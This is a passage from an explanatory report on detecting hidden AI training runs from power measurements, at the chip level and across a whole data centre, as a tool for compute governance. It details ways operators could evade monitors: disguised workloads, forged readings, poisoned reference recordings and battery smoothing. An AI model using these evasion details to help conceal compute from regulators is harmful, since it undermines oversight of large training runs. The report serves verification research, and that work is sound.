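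Replacing the on-chip counter with an outside meter would solve the problem of trust but add other uncertainties. Enskat and Wiesner compared on-chip readings with an outside meter on two kinds of chip and found that they rose and fell together almost perfectly. The gap between them was constant because the rest of the machine used a steady amount of power. A data centre's cooling and power conversion may be much less steady. Epoch AI's method adds 676 watts to a 700-watt H100 for the rest of the server and the building. A 5% uncertainty in those 676 watts would be 34 watts per chip, nearly as much as the entire overhead uncertainty in the A100 tests.

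The researchers don't offer a version of the formula for a whole facility. An operator with many chips can choose how to spread the declared work among them, so the single-chip figures might understate how much computation a cheating operator could hide.

Even if the single-chip figures applied to a large site, a large amount of computation could remain hidden. The data centre in the earlier accounting example had 100,000 H100s, which could perform at most 7.7 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. With β at 0.059, up to 4.5 × 10²⁵ operations could be hidden, more than four times the EU's 10²⁵ threshold. To rule out a hidden run of 10²⁵ operations over 90 days, the site could have no more than about 22,000 chips. With only the energy total and the declared number format, the limit would be about 1,100 chips.

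## Recognising training from measurements on a single chip

Two jobs that use the same total energy can draw power in very different patterns over time. In 2026, three sets of experiments tested whether software could use such patterns to detect training from measurements on one chip or one server, even when the operator tried to disguise the training.

In April 2026, Ansari wrote that no published study had measured how often power-based detection mistakenly flags permitted work, and that nobody had systematically tested classifiers against deliberate disguise. The MIT Supercloud results didn't help with either problem, because every labelled job was undisguised training.

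### Built-in sensors and outside probes

NVIDIA's chips contain sensors that software can read through the NVIDIA Management Library. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) took nine of these readings once a second: how busy the chip and its memory were, how much memory was in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and traffic to and from the rest of the server. Collecting the readings doesn't noticeably slow the job, and they don't include the model's weights or data.

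However, the power reading is fairly crude. It updates only about ten times a second, according to *PowerSensor3* (2025), which describes an open-source power meter. *Part-time Power Measurements* (2023) reports tests of more than 70 NVIDIA chips, in which the A100 and H100 sampled their own power for only 25% of the running time. Even an honest operator's readings can therefore miss short events.

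Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, put a Rogowski coil around the power cables of an NVIDIA H200 NVL. The coil is an external sensor that picks up the magnetic field of a changing current, and theirs took 10 million readings a second. A reconciler could own such a probe, so the operator's software would never handle the readings. But the probe measures only one quantity and doesn't respond to steady current, so a reconciler couldn't use it to measure total energy.

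In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson used the same model of probe and chip at the same hosting company, and took 200,000 readings a second. The main difference is that Kimpson's software learns only the pattern of the declared work, whereas both of the other teams gave their software labelled examples of training and of permitted work.

| | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp | Kimpson |
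|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Nine built-in readings | Current probe | Current probe |
| Who controls it | Operator | Reconciler | Reconciler |
| Hardware | Nine NVIDIA models, up to eight chips at a time | One H200 NVL | One H200 NVL |
| Data | 1,404 runs, about 117 chip-hours | 1,610 recordings of five seconds | 62 runs, 23.4 hours |
| Largest model trained | 70 billion parameters | 21 billion | 168 million |
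| Kept separate for the main test | Runs | Models | Recording days |

### How well the classifiers did

A momentary reading from a chip isn't enough to identify training. In a side experiment, Rahman and Tajdari ran 286 configurations of non-training work on an H100 NVL. In 101 of them, arithmetic per byte of memory traffic fell within the range for training. The main classifier therefore uses 30-second windows, each condensed into 166 numbers that describe the level, spread and rhythm of the readings. A random forest then classifies each window by whether it contains training.

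It classified 98.2% of windows correctly. It flagged 98.9% of training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06% of windows from inference and other permitted work. Nearly half of the training runs were disguised, so this is a much harder test than the Supercloud challenge.

No run appeared in both the training set and the test set, but different runs of the same workload could, which may have made the test a little easier. The effect is probably small, because a simpler version of the classifier averaged 97.6% when the researchers left out one undisguised workload at a time. The classifier also transferred well to new hardware. After training on eight chip models, it was at least 99.4% accurate on the ninth. But classifiers trained on a single consumer graphics card were often right less than half the time on data-centre chips.

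The paper also reports 100% accuracy on undisguised workloads, which seems to conflict with the 3.06% false-alarm rate, since all the permitted work was undisguised. The two figures may come from differently trained classifiers. If so, the 3.06% figure is more relevant, because a reconciler would need a classifier prepared for disguised workloads.

A false-alarm rate of 3.06% is high for continuous monitoring. A chip that runs permitted work all day produces 2,880 windows of 30 seconds, and about 88 of them would be flagged. The mistakes may be concentrated in a few kinds of work. To reduce false alarms, a reconciler could raise the threshold or wait for several flagged windows in a row. The researchers note that a regulator would probably accept more false alarms than a cloud provider, but they don't test a rule for turning flagged windows into alarms.

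Gargiulo and Kulp recorded 17 public models during inference and three kinds of training, along with 25 non-AI workloads such as sorting and matrix multiplication. They tested the classifier only on models excluded from its training data. It correctly distinguished between training, inference and non-AI work 97% of the time, compared with 55% for always guessing the most common category. The classifier didn't use the overall strength of the signal, and each model used the same batch size for inference as for ordinary training, so its accuracy couldn't come simply from training being a larger job.

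The inference in these recordings was incomplete, though, because the models read prompts but never generated answers. Reading a prompt keeps the chip's arithmetic circuits busy, as training does, but generating an answer usually doesn't. A classifier for a real data centre would have to recognise both stages of inference.

### The trace of a weight update

The weight update is the most recognisable part of training in recordings of the chip's electrical current. The forward and backward passes consist largely of big matrix multiplications, which draw a lot of power. During the update, the chip fetches each weight from memory, makes a small correction and writes it back. It does little arithmetic for each number it fetches, so it spends most of the time waiting for memory and its power drops. More of the signal's strength is also at low frequencies during the update. Inference doesn't update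 the weights, so it doesn't produce this dip.

Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier describes each five-second recording as a whole, and can overlook a dip that lasts only a few hundredths of a second. They therefore added a rule that looks for the dip directly:

dip depth = 1 − (lowest 20-millisecond average ÷ median of the whole recording)

If the strength of the current's fluctuations is typically 100 units and briefly falls to 32, the dip's depth is 0.68, about the median for the training that was hardest to detect. The rule relabels a recording as training if the dip is deeper than a threshold, set between 0.32 and 0.47 in different versions of the test. It also requires more than half of the signal's power during the dip to be below 10 kilohertz, because an idle chip produces dips too, but those dips contain more high-frequency noise. On recordings that hadn't been used to set the threshold,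 the rule added 0.6 to 2.5 percentage points to the false-alarm rate.

A reconciler might not need a very fast probe. Reducing the sampling rate to about 38,000 readings a second lowered accuracy only from 97% to 95%. But the chip's built-in power reading, which updates ten times a second, would usually be too slow to catch such a short dip.

The trace may be harder to find in a frontier run. The researchers made sure that every training recording contained at least one complete update, and they used models small enough to train on one chip. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a single training step of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B takes about 6.2 seconds, so a five-second recording would sometimes miss the update. In large runs, developers also often divide the weights among the chips for updating. In the earlier example of a 200-billion-parameter model on 10,000 chips, each chip might update only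 20 million weights. A single chip training a 14-billion-parameter model has to update 700 times as many, so the dip in the large run could be far shorter. The chips would also pause to exchange results, which should cause other dips, but both experiments with probes used only one chip and so could not test this.

### Training in disguise

A disguise changes the timing, intensity or mix of a chip's work so that training looks like something else. Rahman and Tajdari tested 20 families of disguise over five rounds. In each round they designed new disguises to exploit the classifier's weaknesses, then retrained the classifier on the new examples.

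A classifier trained without any examples of disguised training missed one family of disguises completely and detected several others less than 20% of the time. Once it had seen examples of a disguise, it detected all the training hidden in that way. But a developer with something to hide won't supply examples, so it matters more whether the classifier can detect a disguise it hasn't seen. To test this, the researchers left out one family at a time and trained the classifier on the rest.

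| Disguises left out of training | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| Average of the 18 families designed without access to the classifier | 95.2% |
| Lowest of those 18 families | 59% |
| Average of all 20 families | 92.2% |
| The two families designed with access to an earlier classifier | 87% and 43% |

(Gargiulo and Kulp quote the average for unseen disguises as 98.2%, but this is the accuracy over the whole collection.)

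The 43% and 87% come from close to a worst case, in which the operator has a copy of the reconciler's software. The 59% is more worrying in one way, because the disguise behind it came from the first round and required no inside knowledge.

The four families that spread training over several chips did worse, but their detection rates were still at least 99.6%. This is encouraging because any frontier run needs many chips. The researchers think the classifier recognises the traffic between chips, but none of the nine readings measures the fast links between them, so it must be detecting that traffic through its effects on other readings. The tests also used at most one server with eight chips. Training across servers uses a different kind of network, and a sophisticated developer could write lower-level software than the experiments used.

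Gargiulo and Kulp tested four disguises. Three hid full training, in which every weight can change, and the fourth hid light fine-tuning, which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The table shows the share of training recordings detected. The ranges reflect differences between the 17 models.

| Hidden work | Classifier has seen no disguises | Has seen the other three disguises | Has seen all four, but not this model |
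|---|---|---|---|
| Full training, three disguises | 74–100% | 99–100% | 100% |
| Light fine-tuning | 30–74% | 48–88% | 86–100% |
| Light fine-tuning, with the rule for dips | 90–100% | 98–100% | 100% |

The 43% result in Rahman and Tajdari's experiments also came from light fine-tuning. Light fine-tuning is mainly used to adapt an existing model, and training so few weights limits what the model can learn. The weakness therefore matters less for a limit on large training runs than for a rule that also covers changes to finished models.

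Disguising a training run also slows it down. For the four models that Gargiulo and Kulp report, disguises reduced the number of training tokens processed per second by 28–69% compared with undisguised full training. This makes compute accounting more useful, because a disguised run needs more chip-hours. A 10²⁵ FLOP run that takes about 7 million H100 chip-hours undisguised would take 9.8 million with a 28% penalty and about 23 million with a 69% penalty. The residual in the earlier 100,000-chip example was 10.8 million chip-hours, so the run would barely fit with the smallest penalty and would need more than twice the available chip-hours with the largest. However, these penalties come from fine-tuning small models on one chip and could be quite different for a frontier run.

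Rahman and Tajdari argue that no disguise can avoid the extra energy that the backward pass uses for each token. This extra energy limits how much training an operator can do with a given amount of energy. But it isn't enough to identify training in a particular window, because the reconciler doesn't know how many tokens the chip processed.

### Forged readings

An operator that can forge or replay the chip's readings doesn't need a disguise, because even a perfect classifier would find nothing wrong.

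Rahman and Tajdari distinguish between monitoring a cloud customer and inspecting an operator. A cloud customer usually controls only its own software, so the provider can read the sensors itself and trust the result. An operator under inspection controls the whole machine, so the researchers say the hardware must provide three protections. The monitoring software has to get its readings from a source the operator can't alter. The chip has to sign the readings so that no one can substitute or replay them. The machine has to prove that it is running the approved classifier, not a version that labels everything as inference.

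The 98.2% accuracy depends on all three, and the experiments didn't include any of them. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) notes that if neither the chip nor the computer around it is trustworthy, nothing guarantees that the readings are real. It adds that even NVIDIA's secure channel between the two doesn't guarantee an accurate account of the chip's resources.

An outside meter would make forgery harder. Rahman and Tajdari connected a desktop computer to a smart plug and compared the plug's readings with the chip's during 49 workloads. For ordinary workloads, each extra watt in the chip's reading corresponded to an extra 0.97 watts at the wall. Some of the disguises also kept the computer's main processor busy, so the rest of the machine drew 180–230 watts instead of the usual 68–80. The chip's sensors can't detect this extra power, but it showed clearly in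 the plug's readings.

A forger would then have to invent readings that approximately matched the meter. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites NVIDIA documentation for an error of about 5% in the built-in power reading. For a 700-watt H100, the reconciler would have to tolerate a difference of about 35 watts, plus any uncertainty about the rest of the machine.

### Checking the declared work directly

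A reconciler can record the power signature of the permitted work and flag anything that departs from it, instead of looking for training. Scher and Thiergart proposed this "signature" check in 2024. Inspectors get temporary access to the operator's code, confirm that the chips are running the permitted work, such as inference on a particular model, and take measurements while it runs. If later measurements stay close to the recorded signature, the inspectors don't need to see the code again.

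Scher and Thiergart doubted that an ordinary classifier would be reliable against a government. The classifier would have learned from the reconciler's chips and software, which might be quite different from the other country's. A government might also accept large losses of efficiency to avoid detection. If training normally ran at 40% utilisation and inference at 20%, halving the speed of training would make the two look more alike and only double the length of the run. With a signature check, hidden training would have to resemble one specific declared job on the same hardware, which should be much harder.

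The disadvantage is that inspectors would see valuable code, so Scher and Thiergart suggest they might have to live on site for a time with limited communication with their home country. Inspectors could avoid seeing sensitive data, because a model that answers questions about sport should produce much the same signature as one that answers questions about cybersecurity. Baker and colleagues would have the reconciler record signatures on its own similar hardware, inside a secure cluster. The operator would then have no control over the recording, but a signature recorded on one machine would have to be valid for another.

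Kimpson carried out the first experimental test of the idea with an outside probe. The declared work was reading prompts, generating answers and sitting idle. The software learned from recordings of this work alone, using an isolation forest, a method that repeatedly splits data at random and gives high scores to examples that are easy to separate from the rest. Kimpson then set the score threshold so that 5% of a separate set of declared recordings exceeded it.

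The check flagged at least 99.9% of five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. On a separate test day, it wrongly flagged 0.6% of windows in which the model was generating answers and 0.1% of idle windows.

Kimpson also ran it as a continuous monitor, which raised an alarm only when three out of five consecutive windows were flagged. The test day contained 188 complete episodes of training, each lasting between 5 seconds and 4 minutes, hidden among declared inference. The monitor detected all of them, with a median delay of 3 seconds, though in 47 cases an alarm was already active when the episode began. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

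Kimpson didn't test the hardest cases, which are disguised light fine-tuning and disguises designed to defeat this particular check. Most of the disguises appeared only in recordings from the development stage, so the test day provides fresh evidence about only one kind. The margin was also thin. The threshold was 0.629, and the lowest window of the best-hidden run scored 0.658. A few windows of ordinary answer generation scored higher than that.

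An ordinary classifier did almost as well when Kimpson trained it on recordings from the same chip. It also detected all 188 episodes, but raised three false alarms in about half an hour of answer generation, while the signature check raised none. Two classifiers that Kimpson built from Gargiulo and Kulp's published data did much worse. The one trained without disguises completely missed one of three runs in which training and inference ran side by side. The one trained with disguises caught all three but labelled every window of prompt reading as training, even though prompt reading was the only kind of inference in its training data. Some of this may be due to differences in how the two teams processed their signals, since Kimpson's version was also less accurate on the original recordings, at 91% instead of 97%.

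An alarm from the signature check means that the chip's activity didn't match the declaration. Unlike a classifier's alarm, it doesn't identify the activity as training. When the chip ran undeclared non-AI work, the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time. These alarms are correct if the rules require operators to declare everything, but inspectors would still have to find out the cause, which could be a mistake or a harmless change of plan.

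### When the reference recording is wrong

A signature check depends on its reference recording, which the reconciler has to make on a chip the operator controls. In Kimpson's design, the software learns the declared patterns from one part of the reference, and the other part determines the threshold. Kimpson deliberately introduced faults into both parts.

| Fault in the reference | Effect on hidden training | Effect on declared work |
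|---|---|---|
| None | All 188 episodes detected | One alarm in 8.8 hours |
| Prompt reading and idle time missing from both parts | Still flagged | Almost constant alarm when idle |
| The same, but with idle time in the threshold part | All 188 episodes missed | No alarms |
| Training makes up 5% of the threshold part | Best-hidden run missed | Fewer windows flagged |
| Training makes up 7% of the learning part | Full training missed, light fine-tuning still detected | No extra alarms |

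If a declared activity is missing from both parts, the software does not recognise it and raises an alarm whenever it occurs. The monitor is useless until somebody corrects the reference, but the alarms at least alert the reconciler to the problem.

In the other failures, the monitor misses hidden training but raises no more alarms than one that works properly. When idle time is in the threshold part but not in the learning part, the software gives idle windows high scores because they are unfamiliar. This raises the threshold, from 0.629 to 0.786 in this case, and hidden training then scores below it. Training in the threshold part has the same effect. Training in the learning part makes the software treat training as normal, so training gets lower scores.

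An operator would need to contaminate only a small part of the recording. The threshold part lasted about 28 minutes, and 90 seconds of training in it was enough to hide the best-hidden run.

Inspectors could watch the recording to check that only declared work is running, but Scher and Thiergart warn that inspectors may find it difficult to be sure the chip is running the code they see. Re-executing some of the recorded work might help, since it could confirm that the chip produced the declared outputs, but the chip could have done other work too.

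The reconciler can also test the monitor by running known training on the chip. The monitor that failed because of idle time flagged only 0.17% of ordinary training, so one such test would have exposed the fault. But ordinary training is easy to recognise, so a monitor can pass this test and still miss disguised training. When training made up 5% of the threshold part, the monitor flagged more than 99% of ordinary training but missed the best-hidden run. The test therefore has to include training that resembles the declared work as closely as a disguised run would, even though the method was designed to work without such examples.

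Recordings should also cover several days. Kimpson made some references from about four minutes of answer generation on a single day. On average, these flagged 29% of the same activity on other days, compared with 11% of the rest of the same run. The full reference, which drew on several sessions, stayed stable over the five days of the experiment.

Kimpson declared three activities of one small model, but a real operator would have much more to record. A cloud company may serve many models with constantly changing demand, and inspectors would have to return whenever a new activity produced a new signature. One detector can cover several activities, but nobody knows how well the method would work with hundreds of activities.

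### False alarms in a large cluster

One false alarm every 8.8 hours is a low rate for a single chip. If 100,000 chips raised false alarms at this rate, independently of one another, inspectors would receive about 11,000 an hour, or 270,000 a day. For the whole site to average one false alarm a day, each chip could average only one about every 270 years.

The alarm rate at a busy site could be much higher. The chip was idle for 8.35 of the 8.8 hours, and the single alarm came while it was idle. It spent only 28 minutes generating answers. There were no alarms in those minutes, but Kimpson calculates that the true rate could still be as high as 6.3 an hour, which would mean 630,000 alarms an hour across 100,000 chips. It would take about 26 hours of generating answers without an alarm to show with the same confidence that the rate for this work is no higher than one every 8.8 hours. The test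 day included no prompt reading.

However, inspectors wouldn't have to investigate every alarm separately, because a large training run would set off alarms on many chips at once. If each false alarm lasted ten seconds, only about 32 of the 100,000 chips would be showing one at any moment. A 10²⁵ FLOP run spread over 90 days would occupy about 3,250 H100s at 40% utilisation, and alarms on that many chips, about a hundred times the number expected by chance, would be hard to miss.

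The reconciler could also attach probes to a random sample of chips. With 100 probes, there would be a 96% chance that at least one was on a chip used for the hidden run. The probes would produce about 11 false alarms an hour, but most should be brief. A chip that was training for weeks would set off the alarm repeatedly. The operator must not be able to tell which chips are being monitored, or it could train on the others. Since the probes are clamped around visible cables, the reconciler might have to fit dummy probes to the remaining chips.

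These calculations assume that the alarms are independent, which is unlikely. Chips at the same site often run the same software, and an update could change the signature on thousands of them at once. The resulting alarms would look like a large hidden run, and inspectors would have to check the new software before they could rule one out. A single meter for the whole building would avoid combining alarms from thousands of probes, and Kimpson and colleagues have tested that approach in simulation.

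## Recognising training from a building's power meter

A large training run makes a whole site's electricity use rise and fall in a regular rhythm, often about once a second. A reconciler could look for this rhythm with one meter on the building's supply, well away from the operator's chips and software. This works very well in simulation, but nobody has yet reported trying it at a real data centre. Some operators also already smooth out the rhythm for reasons unrelated to concealment.

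### Why a whole site pulses

A site's power draw pulses because the chips in a training run all calculate at the same time, then wait while they exchange results. *EasyRider* (2026), which proposes a new power supply for training racks, reports that an H100's power falls by about 80% almost instantly when communication begins.

The swings would mostly cancel out if each chip's timing were independent. Suppose each of 100,000 chips swings by 300 watts. With random timing, the total typically varies by 300 watts times the square root of 100,000, or about 95 kilowatts. If the chips swing together, it varies by 30 megawatts. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) describes the second case, in which the same sudden step in power reaches the site's distribution units, the substation and the grid connection.

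*AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of the engineering research, explains that inference requests arrive at random and take an unpredictable amount of work. Inference power is therefore irregular from second to second, and over longer periods it follows users' daily and weekly habits. Training, by contrast, can take a site from near full power to its idle level of 20–25% and back within seconds, on a schedule set by the software.

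Grid engineers already treat the pulsing power demand of AI training as a hazard. Groups of generators in different regions can swing against each other 0.1 to 1 times a second, and a large load pulsing at the same rate can make these swings worse. In May 2026, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation issued an alert that, according to Mughees and colleagues, listed AI training and electric arc furnaces as the loads most likely to cause such oscillations.

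Some measurements from working sites support the concern. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) cites recordings of large H100 jobs in which power swung by tens of megawatts per data centre, at intervals from one second to tens of seconds. Ardestani, Piga and colleagues (2026), in *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*, describe a 150-megawatt Meta site with 83,000 NVIDIA GB200 chips. They write that when most of the chips work on one run, the combined swings can threaten grid stability and may damage the site's own electrical equipment.

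The size of the power swing depends on the software as well as the chips. Chips wait only for communication that doesn't overlap with calculation, and developers try to overlap the two because idle chips waste money. Better training software could therefore shrink the swing without anyone intending to hide it.

### The simulated site

Kimpson and colleagues had no recordings from a real multi-chip site, so they generated artificial ones. They simulated training runs with a model that Ko and Zhu (2025) built to study grid stability in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*. Each simulated run has a repeating power cycle with its own frequency, between 0.5 and 1.5 hertz (Hz, cycles per second). The chips calculate for 55–80% of each cycle, then draw about 30% less power while they communicate. The length of individual cycles varies by about 10%.

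Kimpson and colleagues added a slow drift to the rhythm of the main run. A single overheating chip or congested network link can slow the whole run by tens of percent, for tens of seconds to hours. A 20% slowdown would lower a 1 Hz rhythm to 0.8 Hz.

In the simulated site, the main job uses 90% of the peak power, four small training runs share 5%, and four fine-tuning jobs share the other 5%. The site has two versions, one with inference as the main job and one with training. The small jobs run in both, so the detector has to detect the change in the main job rather than just the presence of training.

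Ko and Zhu's work didn't cover inference, so Kimpson and colleagues simulated it themselves. Their inference job averages half of peak power, with random fluctuations whose strength changes slowly as the mix of requests changes, and short bursts of prompt reading at random times. They deliberately made the job noisy, which makes the test harder than it needed to be in that respect. The job fluctuates more than the training run over the frequencies they search, and it behaves like one large job, whereas the fluctuations of separate model copies would partly cancel out. But the method depends on training having a regular rhythm that inference lacks, and the simulated inference lacks one because they designed it that way.

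### Following a moving line

The simulated meter takes 20 readings a second. The detector works on five minutes of readings at a time and starts by cutting them into 36 frames. Each frame lasts 16 seconds and overlaps the next by half.

For each frame, the software calculates a spectrum, which gives the strength of the power's variation at each frequency. A steady rhythm produces a narrow peak, or "line", while random fluctuations spread over the whole range. The software searches from 0.3 to 1.7 Hz, divided into 23 bins, each 0.0625 Hz wide. It then compares each bin with the rest of its frame:

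L = ln(strength in this bin) − ln(median strength in this frame)

A bin of average strength has an L of about 0, and one 7.4 times as strong as the median has an L of 2. Comparing bins within a frame keeps a general rise in the site's power from looking like a rhythm.

Next, the software looks for a path that passes through one bin in every frame, stays on strong bins and moves as little as possible. The score is:

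V = the largest value, over all paths, of [ Σ L(kⱼ, j) − λ × Σ |kⱼ − kⱼ₋₁| ] ÷ N

Here *N* is the number of frames, *kⱼ* is the path's bin in frame *j*, and λ is the penalty for moving by one bin, which the researchers set to 1. The first sum rewards the path for following a strong signal. The second adds up the path's movements from frame to frame.

Suppose a training run's rhythm has an L of 2 in all 36 frames. If the rhythm stays in the same bin throughout, the sum is 72 and V is 2. If it moves by one bin at every step, the path incurs a penalty of 1 for each of its 35 moves, and V is (72 − 35) ÷ 36, or 1.03. The threshold in the simulation was about 0.91, so the detector would still raise an alarm. During inference, a path can only connect chance peaks, which are rarely close together, so the penalties for moving between them cancel much of their strength. One inference trace that the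 researchers show scored 0.73.

There are 23³⁶ possible paths, far too many to try. The Viterbi algorithm avoids trying them all by working forward one frame at a time and keeping only the best path to each bin. It can discard a worse path to the same bin because that path would stay worse whichever bins came next. Researchers have used the algorithm to track submarines by sonar and to search for gravitational waves.

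The researchers compared this tracker with a simpler test that looks for one strong peak at a fixed frequency. The simpler test uses 51-second segments, which give it much narrower frequency bins, about 0.02 Hz wide. This helps if the rhythm is perfectly steady, because all its strength falls into one bin. But a rhythm that drifts from 0.9 to 1.0 Hz spreads over about five bins, so no peak stands out from the background.

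| Typical drift in the rhythm | Viterbi tracker | Fixed-frequency test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 98% |
| 0.1 Hz | 100% | 59% |
| 0.4 Hz | 100% | 23% |

The tracker's detection rate was still 96% with a drift of 1.5 Hz, the largest tested. These rates are for a false-alarm rate of 1% per five-minute window. An idealised test given the average spectra of both kinds of site in advance detected every run, so a better detector could gain at most four percentage points at this drift.

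The false-alarm rate is less certain than the detection rate. The researchers used 200 traces of each kind and set the threshold so that no more than two of the inference traces exceeded it. With a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be three times higher, even if real inference behaved exactly as modelled. Even at 1%, a site that ran only inference would set off about three false alarms a day, since a day contains 288 five-minute windows. A practical monitor would have to combine evidence from many windows.

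### What the meter has to do

The reconciler needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second. The table gives the tracker's detection rate for undisguised training by type of meter.

| Readings per second | Averaging time | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | None | Nearly 100% |
| 2 | None | Nearly 100% |
| 1 | None | 33% |
| 20 | 0.5 seconds | 94% |
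| 20 | 1 second | 32% |

A meter that averages power over one second removes a 1 Hz rhythm because each average includes one complete rise and fall. Taking more of these readings doesn't recover the rhythm.

The limit of two readings a second is slightly optimistic. At that rate, rhythms faster than 1 Hz appear as slower ones, just as a fast-spinning wheel can seem to turn slowly on film. The tracker can follow these false rhythms too, but many meters filter out fast changes to prevent them. A meter with a sharp filter would need about 3.4 readings a second to cover the whole search range.

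This requirement is modest compared with that of the chip-level probes, which take at least tens of thousands of readings a second. But operators' existing monitoring systems may still be too slow. Meta's system polls its critical electrical equipment every three seconds at most, according to Ardestani and colleagues, and the software that limits the site's power uses seven-second averages of its readings. A reconciler would find almost no trace of a once-a-second rhythm in those records.

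Electricity companies may have more suitable equipment. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla, 2026), a review that has not been peer-reviewed, explains that many of them monitor the grid with instruments that report 30 or 60 times a second. These instruments are outside the data centre and don't belong to its operator, so a reconciler might not always have to install anything. However, a measurement on the grid can include several customers, and Mughees and colleagues point out that engineers generally can't tell from it which neighbouring site is causing an oscillation.

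The tracker's detection rate would drop to 45–63% if the site's electrical system, between the chips and the meter, happened to suppress at least 90% of the variation near 1.0–1.2 Hz. Suppressing half of it would make almost no difference.

### Finding disguised runs

Kimpson and colleagues tested eight classes of disguise against the tracker, and only one was very effective. Against the other seven, the tracker caught at least 76% of five-minute windows in every test, and usually nearly all of them. It missed 73% of windows against the strongest version of the eighth.

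A training run that lasts for weeks gives the reconciler thousands of chances, though. To combine them, the researchers compare each window's score with the scores of 5,000 simulated inference windows:

p = (1 + number of inference windows that scored at least as high) ÷ 5,001

The monitor converts each window's p-value, *p*, into a measure of evidence, *e* = 1 ÷ (2√*p*), and multiplies the values of *e* from successive windows. An unusually high score raises the running product and an ordinary one lowers it. The monitor raises an alarm when the product exceeds 1,000. If a window scores higher than all 5,000 inference windows, *e* is about 35, so two such windows in a row are enough to trigger the alarm. An obvious training run would therefore be detected after ten minutes.

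If the windows are independent, this rule limits the chance that an honest site ever triggers a false alarm to 0.1%, however long the reconciler monitors it. A simulation of 2,000 days of honest operation produced three false alarms, which is consistent with that limit.

The monitor flagged 44% of the runs with the strongest disguise within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. Watching for longer wouldn't catch all of the remaining 13%, because the evidence didn't grow over time for 25 of the 200 runs. Within six hours, the monitor caught every run that used a weaker version of the same disguise. A tracker that adds up the evidence from all paths instead of following the best one did only a little better, detecting 36% of the hardest windows instead of 28%.

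The disguise also makes training less efficient. Kimpson and colleagues trained a language model with 30 million parameters and found that the version of the disguise that hid training better needed 93% more computation to reach the same quality, while the other needed 267% more. Adjusting the training settings to suit the better version reduced its extra computation to 81%.

As with the chip-level disguises, the extra computation would make a hidden run harder to fit into the residual. With an 81% penalty, a 10²⁵ FLOP run at the earlier 100,000-chip site would need about 12.7 million chip-hours, more than the 10.8 million left unexplained. But frontier models are thousands of times larger than the one in this experiment, and the researchers don't know whether the penalty would be similar for them. They also searched only a limited range of disguises.

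### How large a run has to be

The simulated training run takes up most of its site, which may not be true of the runs that a reconciler most wants to find. In the 100,000-chip example, a 10²⁵ FLOP run spread over 90 days would occupy only about 3,250 chips, or 3% of the site. Each small training run in the simulation's permitted background draws 1.25% of the peak power, and the researchers set the threshold so that four of these wouldn't normally cause an alarm. A hidden run two or three times the size of one of these might not cause an alarm either.

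In a separate test, a training run that made up half of the load was easy to detect among unrelated work. The researchers also detected every run they tried at lower shares, down to 20% of the power, but most of the other power in those tests went to training and fine-tuning jobs with their own rhythms. The tests therefore don't show whether the tracker could find a run of that size at a site where the rest of the load is inference.

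More meters would help if the run's chips were close together. Meta's site has five buildings and 60 main switchboards, and each switchboard supplies about 1,400 chips on average. A run on 3,250 chips would use a small part of the site's total power but could use nearly all the power from two or three switchboards.

### Other causes of a rhythm

An alarm from the tracker means that something at the site has a regular cycle. It doesn't prove that the cycle comes from training, because several permitted activities could also produce one.

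Some kinds of inference follow a regular pattern. An operator might process a large batch of documents overnight, or test a model on thousands of questions, in repeated rounds of calculation and data transfer. Servers that only read prompts could also follow a regular pattern under constant heavy demand. Kimpson and colleagues simulated inference with regularly timed requests, a looping program unrelated to AI, and three other loads that weren't training. They tested these five loads on three classifiers that could perfectly separate ordinary training from ordinary inference. All three classifiers labelled each load as training at least 97% of the time.

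A more advanced classifier wouldn't solve this, because no analysis of power readings can distinguish two activities that produce the same readings. Inspectors would need another way to follow up an alarm, perhaps chip-level probes that can detect the weight update itself.

Control systems can also make power draw rise and fall regularly. On a single A100, the researchers measured a cycle of 0.31–0.45 Hz from the chip's own power management. They expect this to matter less at a large site, where thousands of chips would cycle at different times and their variations would mostly cancel out. Equipment that acts on many chips at once doesn't have this cancellation. Mughees and colleagues list chillers and pumps that switch on and off together, and systems that cap the power of a group of chips, as sources of variation between 0.1 and 1 Hz. That band overlaps much of the search range.

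Physicists who look for gravitational waves keep catalogues of known false signals in their instruments. Kimpson and colleagues suggest a similar catalogue for each data centre. Compiling it would require access to the site's equipment, and the reconciler would have to keep it secret or accept that each entry creates a blind spot.

Permitted training is harder to deal with because the alarm would be correct in detecting training. The site in the accounting example had declared a 10²⁶ FLOP run, which would produce a strong rhythm for weeks. The tracker can't be used to tell whether a rhythm comes from that run or another one, or how much computation is involved. The site's total energy use would set only a weak limit on any additional work. The method is therefore most useful at a site that has declared only inference, or inference and a few small training jobs.

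### Smoothed loads

Many operators have good reason to flatten their power use because grid companies have begun to require it. Cheerla reports that Southern Company, an American utility, limits variations in a large site's power to 10 megawatts in each narrow band of frequencies between 0.1 and 5 Hz. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* estimates that the power draw of 100,000 H100s working in step would swing by 66.7 megawatts, so a site of that size would have to smooth its load considerably. It could comply and still have a regular swing of several megawatts, which a sensitive detector might find easily.

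One solution is a battery, which can supply power while the chips are calculating and recharge while they wait, so that the meter outside records a steady load. EasyRider's rack-level batteries spread millisecond changes in power over thirty seconds or more, which would leave very little of a 1 Hz rhythm. Larger batteries for a whole site may smooth the load less thoroughly. *Communication Delay Robust Control of BESS for AI Training Load Smoothing* (2026) describes controlling them as an open problem.

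Kimpson and colleagues didn't simulate a battery large enough to flatten the load completely. They say the reconciler could put the meter between the battery and the chips, or measure the battery's own power, which has to follow the load's rhythm to cancel it. Both work well for a battery that serves a building or a row of racks, but if each rack has its own battery, the reconciler would need far more meters, placed much closer to the chips.

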